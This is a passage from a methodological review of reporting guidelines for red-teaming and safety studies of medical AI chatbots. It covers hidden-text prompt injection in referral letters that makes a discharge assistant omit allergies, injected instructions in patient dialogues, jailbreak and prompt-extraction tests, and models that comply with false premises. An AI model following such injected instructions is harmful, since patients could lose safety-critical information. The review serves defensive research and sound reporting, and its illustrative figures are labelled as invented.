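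Classifying a study as quality improvement can change what ethics review requires of it. Stanford's institutional review board office decided that the draft-reply study met the criteria for quality improvement and exempted it from the board's consent requirements. Lee and colleagues said their study was exempt because it had no human participants, a reason that would have applied however the study was classified.

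Calling a project quality improvement does not guarantee an exemption from ethics review, because the rules vary between countries and institutions. In *A practical study on a stepwise simulation intervention guided by video review* (2026), a team at a children's hospital in China used simulation to improve resuscitation in its emergency department. The team labelled the project quality improvement but still obtained ethics approval and written consent from the participants' legal guardians.

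If a red-teaming study used identifiable patient records or examined how clinicians responded to manipulated advice, a review board that accepted the term "quality improvement" too readily might wrongly waive consent. SQUIRE's glossary would be of limited help with the ethics of such a study. It lists harms such as invasion of privacy and distress among staff, but not the misuse of a published attack, which was Lee and colleagues' main ethical concern.

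The label might also affect who finds a paper. *Identifying quality improvement intervention publications* (2011) compared search strategies using sets of papers that experts had already identified, one of which contained 25 papers that two raters had classified as evaluations of a quality improvement intervention. Reviewers looking for such evaluations would have to discard Lee and colleagues' study, a minor inconvenience. Reviewers looking for attacks on language models should still find it because "prompt injection" is in the title, but they could more easily miss an adversarial study with a vaguer title.

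### When a hospital attacks its own assistant

A red-teaming study is quality improvement when a hospital attacks an assistant it already uses, fixes the weakness and tests again. The Colorado project worked in much the same way, but its team learned of problems from feedback rather than attacks. The team revised the tool's prompts during the project, published each version and explained the changes, as SQUIRE's item on the evolution of an intervention requires.

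Suppose the hospital with the discharge-summary assistant hears that a nearby clinic has received a referral letter with hidden text. The hospital's assistant also reads outside letters, so this is a local problem. The context is that about 200 patients with a penicillin allergy go home each month, a doctor approves every draft, and pharmacists check summaries only on weekdays.

In March, the hospital installs a filter that removes invisible text from letters before the assistant reads them, so that the model cannot follow instructions hidden there. In May, it stops relying on the model to mention allergies and has software copy them from the allergy field of the chart into every summary, so that no letter can cause them to be left out.

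Each month, the team runs the same 50 letters with and without hidden text on a copy of the assistant that has no connection to live records. Two pharmacists who do not know which letters contain hidden text check whether each draft mentions the allergy. The team also counts omissions in the drafts for real patients. The figures in this example are invented.

| Month | Change | Omissions with hidden text (of 50) | Omissions without hidden text (of 50) | Omissions in real drafts (of 200) |
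|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | None | 20 | 5 | 12 |
| February | None | 19 | 5 | 13 |
| March | Filter installed | 6 | 5 | 12 |
| April | Filter adjusted | 5 | 6 | 11 |
| May | Allergies copied from chart | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| June | None | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The omission rates were almost the same in January and February, when the hospital changed nothing. This makes it more likely that the filter caused the drop in March, provided the supplier did not update the model that month. With the filter in place, the assistant omitted the allergy about as often with hidden text as without it.

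The filter made no visible difference to real drafts because none of the real letters in those months contained hidden text. The hospital therefore needed the attack tests, rather than measurements of ordinary care, to show that it worked. Copying allergies from the chart also helped ordinary patients, cutting omissions in real drafts from about 12 a month to two or three. The remaining omissions involved patients whose allergy appeared only in a nursing note.

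Under SQUIRE, the team would also report what went wrong. In March the filter deleted legitimate text from 8 of 600 letters, including two medication lists, so the team adjusted it in April. The project took 90 hours of staff time, some of which pharmacists would otherwise have spent on the wards. The team plans to repeat the tests after every supplier update to find out whether the improvement lasts. A hospital whose charts have no separate allergy field could copy the filter but not the second change.

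A report with all of this would be a good quality improvement paper, but it could still overstate how safe the assistant is. Suppose that in April a colleague who knows about the filter writes 50 new letters with the malicious instructions in visible text, and the assistant omits the allergy from 18 of the drafts. The filter blocks one way of delivering the instructions, but the model can still follow them when they arrive another way. A team that tested only its original letters could complete every SQUIRE item without discovering this.

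The hospital would therefore need a second checklist that covers the model and the attack. The team at NYU Langone has already used two checklists together, TRIPOD-LLM for the language model and SQUIRE for the improvement work.

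## How well does TRIPOD-LLM fit a red-teaming study?

TRIPOD-LLM, which the NYU Langone team paired with SQUIRE, is based on TRIPOD, a 2015 guideline that set minimum reporting standards for studies of prediction models, such as those that estimate a patient's risk of a heart attack. TRIPOD+AI (2024) updated these standards for machine learning. *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) extended them to studies that develop, tune or evaluate a language model for healthcare.

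### How the developers made the checklist

The developers worked quickly because researchers were publishing many medical studies of language models without an agreed way to report them. Two members of the team drafted a list from the earlier TRIPOD guidelines and other literature, and their colleagues expanded it to 64 items. In March and April 2024 the team invited 56 people to rate the items in an online survey, and 26 did. Respondents could choose more than one main field; 20 named AI, machine learning, clinical informatics or language processing, and 14 named healthcare. A panel settled the list at an online meeting on two days, the first a day before the survey closed.

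A Delphi survey normally has several rounds, but the article describes only one. Gallifant and colleagues call the process "expedited" and acknowledge that it may have limited the consensus and the range of views. They looked for statisticians, clinicians, ethicists, journal editors, regulators and patient advocates, among others, but their list does not include security researchers. This may help explain why the checklist has no item about attackers. The developers knew of red teaming in medicine, since they cite the preprint by Crystal Chang and colleagues in a passage on hallucinations, bias and other risks.

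### Which items apply to an attack

The checklist is modular, with each item coded for the research designs and tasks to which it applies. Authors choose from four designs: building a new model, developing methods, evaluating an existing model, and evaluating a model as part of clinical work. Red teaming usually falls under "LLM evaluation", which covers tests of a model's accuracy or suitability for a healthcare task and "may also include evaluating the risks and biases" of using the model. Attack studies are therefore within the guideline's scope.

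A study can have more than one design. Pan and colleagues built software to attack models, and their study could also count as methods development because that category includes new ways to evaluate models. If a hospital tested its discharge-summary assistant during real clinical work, the study would count as an evaluation in a healthcare setting.

Authors also choose from nine tasks. The obvious choice for Lee and colleagues would be "conversational agent", but the checklist's key has no code for it. This has little practical effect because only three lines of the checklist depend on the task. Still, an author who followed the codes strictly could skip item 7a, which covers the quality of the model's answers and the errors in them. Choosing "long-form question-answering" as well would avoid this. A bigger problem for chatbot studies is that no item covers the course of a conversation, such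 as the turn at which an attack entered and the turn at which the researchers measured its effect.

Gallifant and colleagues count 19 main items and 50 subitems, although the printed checklist has 49 lines. According to the codes, 41 of those lines apply to Lee and colleagues' experiment, but four of them concern patient data or clinical outcomes, which the experiment did not have. The table below shows how the most relevant items fit a red-teaming study, followed by information that no item covers.

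| Item | What authors report | Fit with a red-teaming study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Task, target population and "outcome to be predicted" | Awkward: testers try to cause a failure, not to predict an outcome |
| 3b, 19d | Intended use, users and human oversight | Helpful: shows who might catch an error |
| 5b | Distribution of the data | Awkward: testers write or choose the cases |
| 5e | Missing and imbalanced data, reasons for omitting data | Awkward, but could reveal discarded cases |
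| 6a | Model name, version and last date of training | Helpful |
| 6c | How the model generated its text, including settings | Helpful |
| 7b | Relevance of the outcome measure to real use | Helpful: links the attack success rate to care |
| 7c | Definition of the outcome, date of testing | Helpful |
| 7d, 8c | Who or what judged the answers, and how well judges agreed | Helpful |
| 7e | Comparison with other models, people or benchmarks | Partly helpful: does not mention a control without the attack |
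| 9a, 9b | How the authors developed and selected prompts | Helpful |
| 12 | Computing time or cost | Helpful: indicates the effort behind an automated attack |
| 14c, 14d | Protocol and registration | Not required for a laboratory attack |
| 17 | Model performance on pre-specified measures | Awkward: the attack's success becomes the model's "performance" |
| None | Threat model, including the attacker's access | Absent |
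| None | Number of attempts and stopping rule | Absent |
| None | Control condition | Absent |
| None | Reasons for the sample size | Absent |
| None | Grading of severity | Absent |
| None | Notice to the model's developer | Absent |

### Where the checklist helps

TRIPOD-LLM's items on the model are the most useful, because a finding about one version may not hold for the next. Elmaağaç, Özercan and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of guideline-based male infertility responses by large language models*, put the same 88 questions to ChatGPT, Perplexity and DeepSeek in May 2025 and again in May 2026. They found potential safety concerns in seven of DeepSeek's 88 answers in 2025 and in none in 2026. Between the two tests, the company had replaced DeepSeek R1 with V4. This was an accuracy study with neutrally worded questions, but vulnerabilities can also appear or disappear between versions.

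Lee and colleagues gave names such as "GPT-4o-mini", which can cover more than one release. *When helpfulness backfires* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025) does better by giving the dated release, "gpt-4o-mini-2024-07-18". Researchers who test chatbots through a public website often cannot identify the exact release, so the date of testing matters more. Geduk, Çapar and Hasırcı (2026), in *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology*, recorded the model name shown on each website and the date of every query.

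Chen and colleagues' study is a good example of how to report several other items. It tested how five older models responded to a misleading premise. The researchers asked the models for a letter telling patients to switch from a brand-name drug to its generic equivalent because of new side effects, although the two names refer to the same drug. All three OpenAI models complied in all 50 cases. The paper reports the maximum answer length and the temperature, a setting that controls how much a model's answers vary. Lee and colleagues' main text doesn't report either setting.

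Chen and colleagues used another company's model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, as the judge because models tend to favour answers from their own family. Two people checked 50 of its decisions without seeing each other's ratings, and agreed with 98% of them. All 50 concerned answers from one model, so the judge may have been less accurate on the others, but readers can see this and allow for it. Lee and colleagues did not identify their judge, which is the most serious omission in their article. Items 7d and 8c would have prompted them to do so.

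Chen and colleagues do not mention TRIPOD-LLM in their paper, although three of the nine had helped to write it. Authors can evidently report a test of this kind well without citing a checklist.

The prompt items would also have helped readers of Lee and colleagues' article. Item 9a covers how authors designed and selected their prompts, so the team would have had reason to explain how it developed its "refined" attack on the flagship models. The item concerns the process and not the exact wording, so a team could comply without publishing a working attack.

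### Items that assume prediction

Other items fit only if authors interpret them loosely. Under item 1, the title should identify the "outcome to be predicted". A red-teaming study involves no prediction, but its title could name the failure the researchers were looking for, such as a missing allergy.

Item 5b, on the distribution of the data, can be useful if authors interpret it sensibly. Chen and colleagues ranked drugs by how often their generic names appear in large collections of text used to train models, then took ten drugs from each of five points in the ranking, from the most common names to much rarer ones. Readers can therefore see that the result does not depend only on obscure drugs. However, a reader used to prediction studies might assume the ranking shows how often patients ask about each drug, which it does not.

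In item 5e, "imbalanced data" normally means that one outcome is much rarer than another among the patients studied. In an attack study, the researchers set the balance themselves, as Lee and colleagues did by running equal numbers of attacked dialogues and controls. "Missing data" could reasonably include requests for which the model returned nothing. The item's most useful requirement is that researchers explain why they omitted data, because testers may discard failed attacks.

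The rule on protocols is harder to defend. Only evaluations in healthcare settings have to state where readers can find the protocol and whether the study was registered. For example, *Evaluating interactions of patients with large language models for medical information*, which followed TRIPOD-LLM, gives its German Clinical Trials Register number. A laboratory attack study need not report either, yet item 17 refers to "pre-specified" measures. Without a dated protocol, readers have to trust that the authors chose their scoring rule before seeing the answers. A protocol would have been useful for Lee and colleagues' article, which gives two versions of its scoring rule.

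### What the checklist leaves out

The most important omission from TRIPOD-LLM is the threat model. Under item 19d, a paper on the discharge assistant would state that the assistant reads outside letters and that a doctor approves every draft. The paper would not have to state that the attacker can edit a referral letter but cannot log in to the hospital's systems. An attacker is neither an intended user nor part of the target population, so the checklist has no natural place for this information.

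TRIPOD-LLM does not require a control condition, but Geduk and colleagues' results show why one is useful. They gave five chatbots 200 diagnostic cases in three forms: without a hint, with a hint at a wrong diagnosis, and with the same wrong diagnosis attributed to a specialist. When the prompt cited the specialist, 64.5% of the chatbots' diagnoses were wrong. But 41.2% were wrong without a hint, so the specialist's false opinion added about 23 percentage points to the error rate. An author who reported only the 64.5% could still complete item 7e by comparing the five chatbots with each other.

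In the same study, Geduk and colleagues explain that they did no formal sample size calculation because they had no reliable estimate of the effect to expect. They chose 200 cases because similar studies had used about that many and because one of them had to enter every query by hand. They also explain why they ran each case only once in each form, and they warn that their results do not show how much the answers vary. These justifications are modest, but readers can judge them. TRIPOD-LLM has no item for the reasons behind a sample size, although CHART, the guideline for chatbot studies, covers sample size.

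The number of attempts matters most when testers find nothing. *Development and evaluation of a lightweight large language model chatbot* describes Med-Pal, a chatbot for questions about medicines. Its developers tried prompt injections, jailbreaks and attempts to extract its hidden instructions, inspected the answers by eye and published a random sample of them. They report that Med-Pal answered appropriately, but in describing these results they give neither the number of prompts nor a rule for what would have counted as a failure by the chatbot. If ten independent attacks all fail, the success rate of such attacks could still be as high as 26% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). After 1,000 failed attacks, that limit falls to 0.3%.

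Following TRIPOD-LLM would have required the Med-Pal team to describe how it designed the prompts and who inspected the answers. Some authors would also give the number of attempts under item 9a, but the item doesn't require them to do so or to explain why they stopped.

Item 7a includes the type of errors, but no item covers how much harm an error could do. Elmaağaç and colleagues assessed this anyway, judging that seven of the 528 answers raised a potential safety concern and that none was likely to cause immediate or serious harm. TRIPOD-LLM also has no item on whether the researchers told the model's developer about a weakness before publication. Readers deciding whether to keep using a product would want to know that, and whether the developer has fixed the weakness.

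### When a hand-picked test looks like a sample

Even a complete and accurate TRIPOD-LLM checklist can mislead readers about a red-teaming study. In prediction research, the test data are normally a sample of patients, so the error rate is an estimate of the rate among similar patients. The items on target population, data distribution and performance rely on that assumption. Red teamers instead look for the cases in which a model is most likely to fail.

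Suppose the testers of the discharge assistant write 200 referral letters with hidden text, try them on an early version, and keep the 50 that work best. On the current version, the assistant omits the allergy from 20 of these 50 drafts. Testing the other 150 letters would have revealed only four more omissions, so the failure rate is 40% on the chosen letters and 12% on all 200. Neither figure applies to the hospital's ordinary patients, whose letters almost never contain hidden text.

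The authors could nevertheless give "patients with a penicillin allergy" as their target population, describe the age and sex of the 50 patients, and report the assistant's performance as 60%. Each entry would be true, but a reader who combined them might conclude that the assistant omits the allergy for two in five allergic patients.

Conscientious authors would mention the 150 discarded letters under item 9a or 5e. TRIPOD-LLM's separate checklist for abstracts also covers "any selective use of data", a good safeguard because many people read only the abstract. But these items help only if authors realise that referral letters count as prompts or data.

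The word "performance" causes a similar difficulty. If an attack succeeds in 94.4% of dialogues, as in Lee and colleagues' main experiment, the models' performance is 5.6%. That looks like very low accuracy, but the same models gave safe advice in almost all the control dialogues.

In *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine*, Crystal Chang and colleagues took the prompts that their participants had written to stress-test older models and ran them on GPT-4o, which came out after the event. GPT-4o gave inappropriate answers 20.4% of the time, compared with 16% for GPT-4. Because the prompts were the same, these figures are useful for comparing the two models on those prompts, but they don't estimate how often GPT-4o gives doctors bad answers. The GPT-4o figure may also miss some of that model's weaknesses, because participants could not search for them during the event.

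Researchers often evaluate language models on examination questions, and these studies have the same problem because the questions are not a sample of patients either. But people who write examinations do not usually choose questions because a particular model gets them wrong.

### The case for the guideline

Gallifant and colleagues have a reasonable answer to some of these criticisms. They say the checklist "is not a quality appraisal tool" and does not prescribe how to evaluate a model. They also describe its items as minimum recommendations, so red-teamers can add a threat model, a control condition and anything else readers need.

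This answers well the objection that a weak experiment can satisfy the checklist. It is less convincing about the missing items, because readers of an attack study need to know what the attacker could do as much as which model was tested.

TRIPOD-LLM's developers also encourage journals to enforce it and funders to require plans for following it. They think it "can and should inform" the work of assurance laboratories, which check clinical AI systems. A laboratory that used the checklist to review a security test could approve a report that never described the attacker.

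TRIPOD-LLM's developers designed it to change, which is the strongest part of the reply. They planned for a panel to review new research and public comments every three months. The panel could add, split or retire items and revise the design categories. The modular format would make it easy to add a category for adversarial evaluation, with its own items, without creating work for researchers reporting other kinds of studies.

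The planned schedule would have allowed about seven panel meetings by December 2026, but there is little public sign of any revision so far. The EQUATOR Network's entry for *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* dates from 10 January 2025, two days after the article appeared, and the network's *Blog Archives* page of TRIPOD extensions lists nothing newer. Gallifant and colleagues direct readers to the TRIPOD-LLM website for the current version and tell authors to cite the version they used, but the site's front page shows no version number or list of changes.

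### How researchers have used it

Authors who follow TRIPOD-LLM often find that parts of it do not apply. Elmaağaç and colleagues followed it "where applicable" and explained that several items were irrelevant because they had no patient data, human participants or outcome prediction. Another team wrote "N/A" against ten of the 49 lines in the form titled *The TRIPOD-LLM Statement: A Targeted Guideline For Reporting Large Language Models Use*. Those answers may be appropriate, since several lines are conditional and no study involves every task, but Elmaağaç and colleagues' approach is more informative because readers can see why the items did not apply.

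TRIPOD-LLM lists what to report, which can remind researchers to plan carefully but cannot ensure that they do. Some authors credit it with too much, as when *The Performance of DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 3 in Complex Medical Scenarios* states that it "ensured a structured protocol".

The largest study of reporting in this field suggests that basic details are often missing. Suh, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies*, checked 246 radiology papers published between November 2022 and December 2024 for key information drawn from TRIPOD-LLM and MI-CLEAR-LLM, a checklist for studies of language model accuracy in healthcare. They also compared papers published before and after 25 July 2024, when the TRIPOD-LLM preprint appeared.

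| Information reported | All papers (246) | Before 25 July 2024 (124) | From 25 July 2024 (122) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact model version | 27.6% | 26.6% | 28.7% |
| Date of access | 35.8% | 37.1% | 34.4% |
| Full prompts | 41.1% | 51.6% | 30.3% |
| Number of times the authors ran each query | 22.8% | 27.4% | 18.0% |
| Temperature or similar settings | 16.7% | 13.7% | 19.4% |

(The article's text gives 13.8% instead of 16.7% for the settings.) Of these changes, only the fall in the share of papers giving their full prompts remained statistically significant after Suh and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons. Over the same period, the share giving only part of their prompts rose from 25.8% to 40.2%.

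Suh and colleagues' results are better read as describing reporting before TRIPOD-LLM could have had much effect than as evidence that it failed or made reporting worse. All of the papers appeared before the journal version of the guideline, and many of the later ones had probably been submitted before the preprint came out, a delay that Suh and colleagues acknowledge. The results are still worrying for readers of attack studies, because the number of runs and the settings, which affect how far to trust an attack success rate, were among the details most often left out.

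A smaller review of kidney medicine has the same limitation. In *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology*, Unger, Soffer and colleagues (2025) applied TRIPOD-LLM to 23 studies and found that authors often omitted details of their data and prompts and seldom shared code. They had searched for the studies on 21 July 2024, four days before the TRIPOD-LLM preprint appeared.

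*Multiturn Large Language Model–Based Conversational Agents for Patients With Cancer and Caregivers* reviews eight studies of chatbots that hold longer conversations, the type of system that Lee and colleagues simulated. Five of the studies gave part of their prompts and three gave none. Only one of the eight cited TRIPOD-LLM.

These reviews cannot show whether the guideline improves reporting, and none focused on adversarial testing. A fair test would compare papers submitted well before and well after January 2025, using a standard scoring method. *Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline* (2025) provides an updated scoring system for prediction-model studies, whereas Suh and colleagues had to choose their own elements from two checklists.

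## Do the chatbot and clinical-trial guidelines fit better?

CHART, the guideline for studies of chatbot health advice, suits Lee and colleagues' experiment better than TRIPOD-LLM does. Its developers wrote it for researchers who ask a chatbot questions and judge its advice. It appeared in six journals in August 2025, according to the EQUATOR Network's *Reporting guideline for Chatbot Health Advice studies* (2025). One of them, *JAMA Network Open*, published Lee and colleagues' article four months later. CONSORT-AI, the guideline for randomised trials of AI systems, fits laboratory attacks poorly but suits experiments on whether doctors follow a model's bad advice.

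### What CHART adds

The CHART Collaborative began work on *Reporting Guideline for Chatbot Health Advice Studies* (2025) by reviewing 137 chatbot studies. Fewer than 40% gave details such as the date of testing or the number of prompts. The group then invited 1,043 people to a Delphi survey, and 531 completed both rounds, compared with 26 respondents in TRIPOD-LLM's single round. A panel of 48 settled the checklist over 12 hours of meetings, and researchers who had written earlier chatbot studies tested it on published papers. The panel included ethicists, regulatory experts and four patient partners, but the article mentions no security researchers.

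The checklist has 12 items and 39 subitems. Item 5a has authors describe how their prompts evolved and who worked on them. TRIPOD-LLM's item on prompts is similar, but the word "evolution" in item 5a makes it harder for authors to leave out failed versions.

Item 6c covers whether the researchers entered prompts in separate chat sessions. A chatbot's answers can depend on earlier messages in the conversation. If testers ran an attack and its control in the same session, the malicious instructions could affect the control, and the experiment would understate the attack's effect.

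Authors must also give the day, month and year of their queries, as well as the city and country where they ran them. Lee and colleagues gave only the months. If a provider updated its model halfway through a month, exact dates would show which runs came before the change.

Under item 8, authors explain how they chose their sample size, which the CHART Collaborative describes as the number of independent responses. Lee and colleagues' 108 attacked dialogues came from only 12 scenarios, so the team would have had to consider how independent the dialogues were. The checklist's accompanying diagram has spaces for the total number of prompts, repeated queries and invalid responses. Med-Pal's developers reported that their chatbot withstood attacks but didn't give the number of attempts, an omission the diagram would have made obvious.

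CHART requires a protocol from every study, including the laboratory attacks that TRIPOD-LLM exempts.

Item 7biii only partly addresses blinding in attack studies. It covers whether evaluators knew which chatbot they were judging, which matters because they might favour a familiar product. In an attack study, evaluators who know that a dialogue contains an attack may also look harder for harm. The item does not cover this, so authors could truthfully report that evaluators were blinded even if they knew which dialogues were controls.

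CHART's item 10c covers harmful, biased or misleading responses, but not how severe the harm might be. Its checklist for abstracts leaves this item out. An attack study is unlikely to omit harmful responses from its abstract, because they are its main result, but a study of ordinary accuracy that found a few dangerous answers could leave them out of its abstract and still follow the checklist.

### Honest questions and reference answers

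The CHART Collaborative gives the examples of a doctor asking a chatbot whether a patient should have colorectal cancer screening and a patient asking about surgery for acid reflux. Both want a correct answer, and researchers can compare the chatbot's reply with a clinical guideline or a specialist's opinion. Items 7a and 10a fit this kind of comparison, since authors define the "ground truth" and report how well the chatbot's answers agreed with it.

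Many adversarial tests can meet that requirement, because CHART's glossary allows the ground truth to be a set of criteria. A test of the discharge-summary assistant could require the draft to mention the allergy, and a misleading-premise test could require the model to reject the false claim. Criteria for jailbreak tests are harder to set, because experts may disagree about whether the best reply is a refusal, a warning or a partial answer.

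The assumption that users write the whole prompt causes more trouble. CHART's glossary defines a prompt as "the input provided by users", but in Lee and colleagues' experiment the patient was the user, and software added the malicious instructions to the patient's message. Researchers who took the definition literally could print the patient's questions and describe how they evolved, but leave out the injected text. They could leave out hidden text in a referral letter for the same reason. No CHART item covers who the attacker is or what they can access.

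The closest item to a control condition is 2b, where authors state the study's intervention and comparator as part of its aims. Lee and colleagues could have named the attack as the intervention and the dialogue without the attack as the comparator. But no item in the results section specifically requires reporting the failure rate without the attack.

CHART also requires authors to provide their prompts and all of the chatbot's responses, with no exception for dangerous ones. Lee and colleagues withheld their full attack prompts, so they could not have fully complied.

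The discharge assistant may fall outside CHART, because CHART covers chatbots that summarise medical evidence or give health advice, and the assistant summarises a patient's chart. A report on the assistant could still follow the useful CHART items.

A completed checklist can reveal little about what a paper reports. One completed *CHART Checklist* lists page numbers, as the instructions recommend, and gives page 7 for ten of the subitems, including the one that requires authors to provide all of the chatbots' responses. That page also describes the models and the testing, so it could hardly contain every response, although it might direct readers to a supplement. An editor who checked only that every row had an entry would not notice that the responses might be missing.

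The CHART Collaborative planned to consider changes every six months until 2026. Defining "prompt" to include text from any source would be a small change, and the existing items would then cover injected instructions.

### REFINE and other language-model checklists

*Reporting checklist for foundation and large language models in medical research (REFINE)* (2026) has a wider scope, covering language models and other foundation models (large general-purpose models), including those that interpret medical images. Over two Delphi rounds, 54 experts helped produce its 44 items. About two-thirds of the development group specialised in AI for radiology, and nobody outside the group formally tested the checklist before its release.

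REFINE covers how hard the testers tried better than CHART does. Item 3.2 covers the number of attempts and who made them, and item 3.3 covers how the researchers chose among multiple outputs. A team that ran each referral letter ten times and kept only the worst draft would have to disclose that. REFINE's item 2.5 covers memory, which matters because some chatbots carry information from one conversation to the next, so the separate sessions in CHART's item 6c may not isolate the control from the attack.

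Two safety items are relevant to red teaming. Item 6.4 includes foreseeable misuse, and item 6.5 covers safety testing, such as screening for harmful recommendations. But both treat safety testing as one step in preparing a system for use, while in an attack study it is the whole experiment. An author could satisfy item 6.4 by naming prompt injection as a foreseeable misuse, without stating what the attacker can access.

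REFINE also covers contamination, the risk that a model's training data included the test material. This is as relevant to attacks as to exam questions. If a developer has trained a model to resist a published set of attacks, a low success rate on that set is weak evidence that the model will resist new ones.

The rule on keeping test data separate is harder to apply. Authors must confirm that they did not use test cases to improve their prompts. Pan and colleagues' attacking program broke this rule by design, because it altered each question in response to the model's previous answers. The rule makes sense for a fixed attack, where a team could develop its hidden text on 20 letters and report the success rate on 30 others.

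The table below shows how CHART and REFINE deal with the information that TRIPOD-LLM leaves out.

| Missing from TRIPOD-LLM | CHART | REFINE |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Absent | Partial: foreseeable misuse (6.4), but not the attacker's access |
| Number of attempts and stopping rule | Partial: evolution of prompts (5a) | Partial: number of attempts (3.2), but no stopping rule |
| Control condition | Partial: comparator in the aims (2b) | Partial: effect of different prompts (5.7) |
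| Reasons for the sample size | Covered (8) | Absent |
| Grading of severity | Partial: harmful responses (10c) | Partial: types of failure (5.5) |
| Notice to the model's developer | Absent | Absent |

Other checklists, such as MI-CLEAR-LLM, do not appear to fill the gaps. DEAL, another recent checklist, has one version for teams that develop models and another for teams that use existing ones. The AI section of the EQUATOR Network's *Reporting guidelines under development for other study designs* includes projects on mental health research and gastrointestinal endoscopy, but none on adversarial testing.

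Radiology provides the best evidence of what researchers leave out when reporting isn't required. As well as the missing versions and settings, Suh and colleagues found that only 62 of 246 papers (25.2%) mentioned whether the researchers had used an application programming interface, which lets software send requests directly to a model. A public chat website may add its own instructions and filters, so an attack could succeed on the website and fail through the interface, or the reverse. Both CHART and REFINE cover how researchers accessed the model.

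Repetition and blinding were also weak points. Of the 51 papers that reported running queries more than once, 28 analysed how consistent the answers were. Of the 47 papers that compared a model with human readers, 20 mentioned whether those readers were blinded. All of these papers appeared before CHART and REFINE.

### What CONSORT-AI covers

CONSORT-AI adds 14 items to the general CONSORT guideline. Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues presented it in *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (2020), before ChatGPT existed, and they had few examples to work from. When they searched the US trial registry in May 2019, they found 316 AI trials, only seven of which had published results.

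Suppose a hospital recruits 60 doctors to review drafts from the discharge assistant. It randomly assigns half to accurate drafts and the other half to a set in which some drafts omit a penicillin allergy. All the patients are invented. The table shows what the hospital might report under each item.

| Item | What authors report | In the invented trial |
|---|---|---|
| 1a,b (i) | Use of AI and type of model | A large language model |
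| 1a,b (ii) | Intended use, in the title or abstract | Drafting discharge summaries |
| 2a (i) | Place in the clinical pathway, intended users | Doctors edit and approve each draft |
| 4a (i) | Which participants were eligible | Doctors who regularly discharge patients |
| 4a (ii) | Which input data were eligible | Charts that record a penicillin allergy |
| 4b | How the system fitted into the trial setting | A training copy of the records system |
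| 5 (i) | Version | The release, and any change during the trial |
| 5 (ii) | How the team obtained and selected input data | Who wrote the charts and letters |
| 5 (iii) | Handling of poor or missing input data | What happened when a letter failed to load |
| 5 (iv) | Users' part in handling input data, expertise needed | Whether doctors could request a new draft |
| 5 (v) | The system's output | A one-page summary, with or without the allergy |
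| 5 (vi) | How the output contributed to decisions | What doctors changed before approving a draft |
| 19 | Any analysis of performance errors | Omissions that the team had not planted |
| 25 | Access to the system or its code | The supplier's licence and restrictions |

Item 19 is the most relevant to safety. Authors report the results of any error analysis and how they identified the errors, or explain why they did no analysis. They decide what counts as an error. Liu and colleagues included the item because AI systems can fail in ways that are hard to foresee, and a widely used system could repeat the same failure many times. Their example is an invisible change to a medical image that completely alters the system's diagnosis. An attacker could make such a change deliberately, much as someone could hide text in a referral letter.

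Still, item 19 does not require teams to look for failures, since a team that did no error analysis can comply by explaining why. The item also does not distinguish a system's ordinary mistakes from those that an attacker provokes.

The *CONSORT 2025 statement* replaced the 2010 version that CONSORT-AI is based on. It names many extensions but not CONSORT-AI, and it generally advises using the existing version of any relevant extension until its developers align it with the new statement. As of early December 2026, no updated CONSORT-AI appears to have been published, so authors need both the 2025 checklist and the 2020 extension.

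The item numbers in CONSORT-AI no longer match those in the main CONSORT checklist. CONSORT-AI's item 19 belongs with harms, which were item 19 in CONSORT 2010 and are now items 15 and 27. CONSORT's new item 19 covers whether the staff who enrolled or assigned participants could see the random allocation sequence. Authors should therefore match the two checklists by subject.

### Why randomising prompts does not make a trial

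Testers of the discharge assistant could randomly choose which 25 of their 50 letters receive hidden text. This would be random assignment, but the letters are input data, which CONSORT-AI (item 4a (ii)) keeps separate from participants (item 4a (i)). The CONSORT items on who enrolled participants, what other care they received and what harms they suffered would not apply.

Random assignment also gives clinical researchers two groups that differ only by chance, which they need because a patient cannot both take a drug and go without it over the same week. Software testers mostly do not have this problem, since a model can process the same letter with and without hidden text in separate sessions. Running every letter both ways, as Lee and colleagues did with their scenarios, gives a closer comparison than dividing the letters into two groups.

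Randomisation is still useful in laboratory tests. If testers run the attacks and controls in random order, an update to the model halfway through is less likely to affect one condition more than the other. Showing the drafts to judges in random order does the same for the effects of tiredness. Authors should report these steps, though they do not turn an experiment on software into a clinical trial.

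Repeating runs does not create participants either. A thousand runs of one letter would give the assistant's failure rate on that letter precisely, but little information about other letters.

An attack study also stops at the model's answer, before anyone makes a decision or receives treatment, so it measures no effect on health. CONSORT-AI's glossary defines a health outcome loosely, as a variable used to assess the effects of an intervention, but even if the attack success rate met that definition, the study would still have no participants. Readers who see "randomised trial" in a title reasonably expect that people took part, and a systematic reviewer might give the study too much weight as evidence about care.

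### Trials of faulty advice

A study that randomly assigns people to receive correct or deliberately faulty advice is a trial in the ordinary sense. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes one that ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's recommendation. All 44 participating doctors had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate a model's output critically.

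Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The 22 doctors in the control group received error-free recommendations. The other 22 received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Three blinded physicians scored the answers on the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

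| Measure | Error-free advice | Faulty advice | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

These averages probably understate the effect of a single piece of bad advice, because three of the six recommendations in the faulty-advice group were correct. If both groups did equally well on those three cases, the unadjusted gap of 11.6 points in the reasoning score came entirely from the other three, where it would be about 23 points. The planted errors might instead have made doctors distrust the correct recommendations too, which would spread the effect across all six cases. Separate results for the faulty cases would help show which happened.

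The control group also had the model's help, so the trial shows that faulty advice made doctors 14 points less accurate than correct advice did, but not whether it made them less accurate than they would have been without the model. A third group without the model would have answered that question. KAUST's *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026), a Saudi university's announcement of a talk, wrongly describes the 14-point fall as "relative to unassisted physicians".

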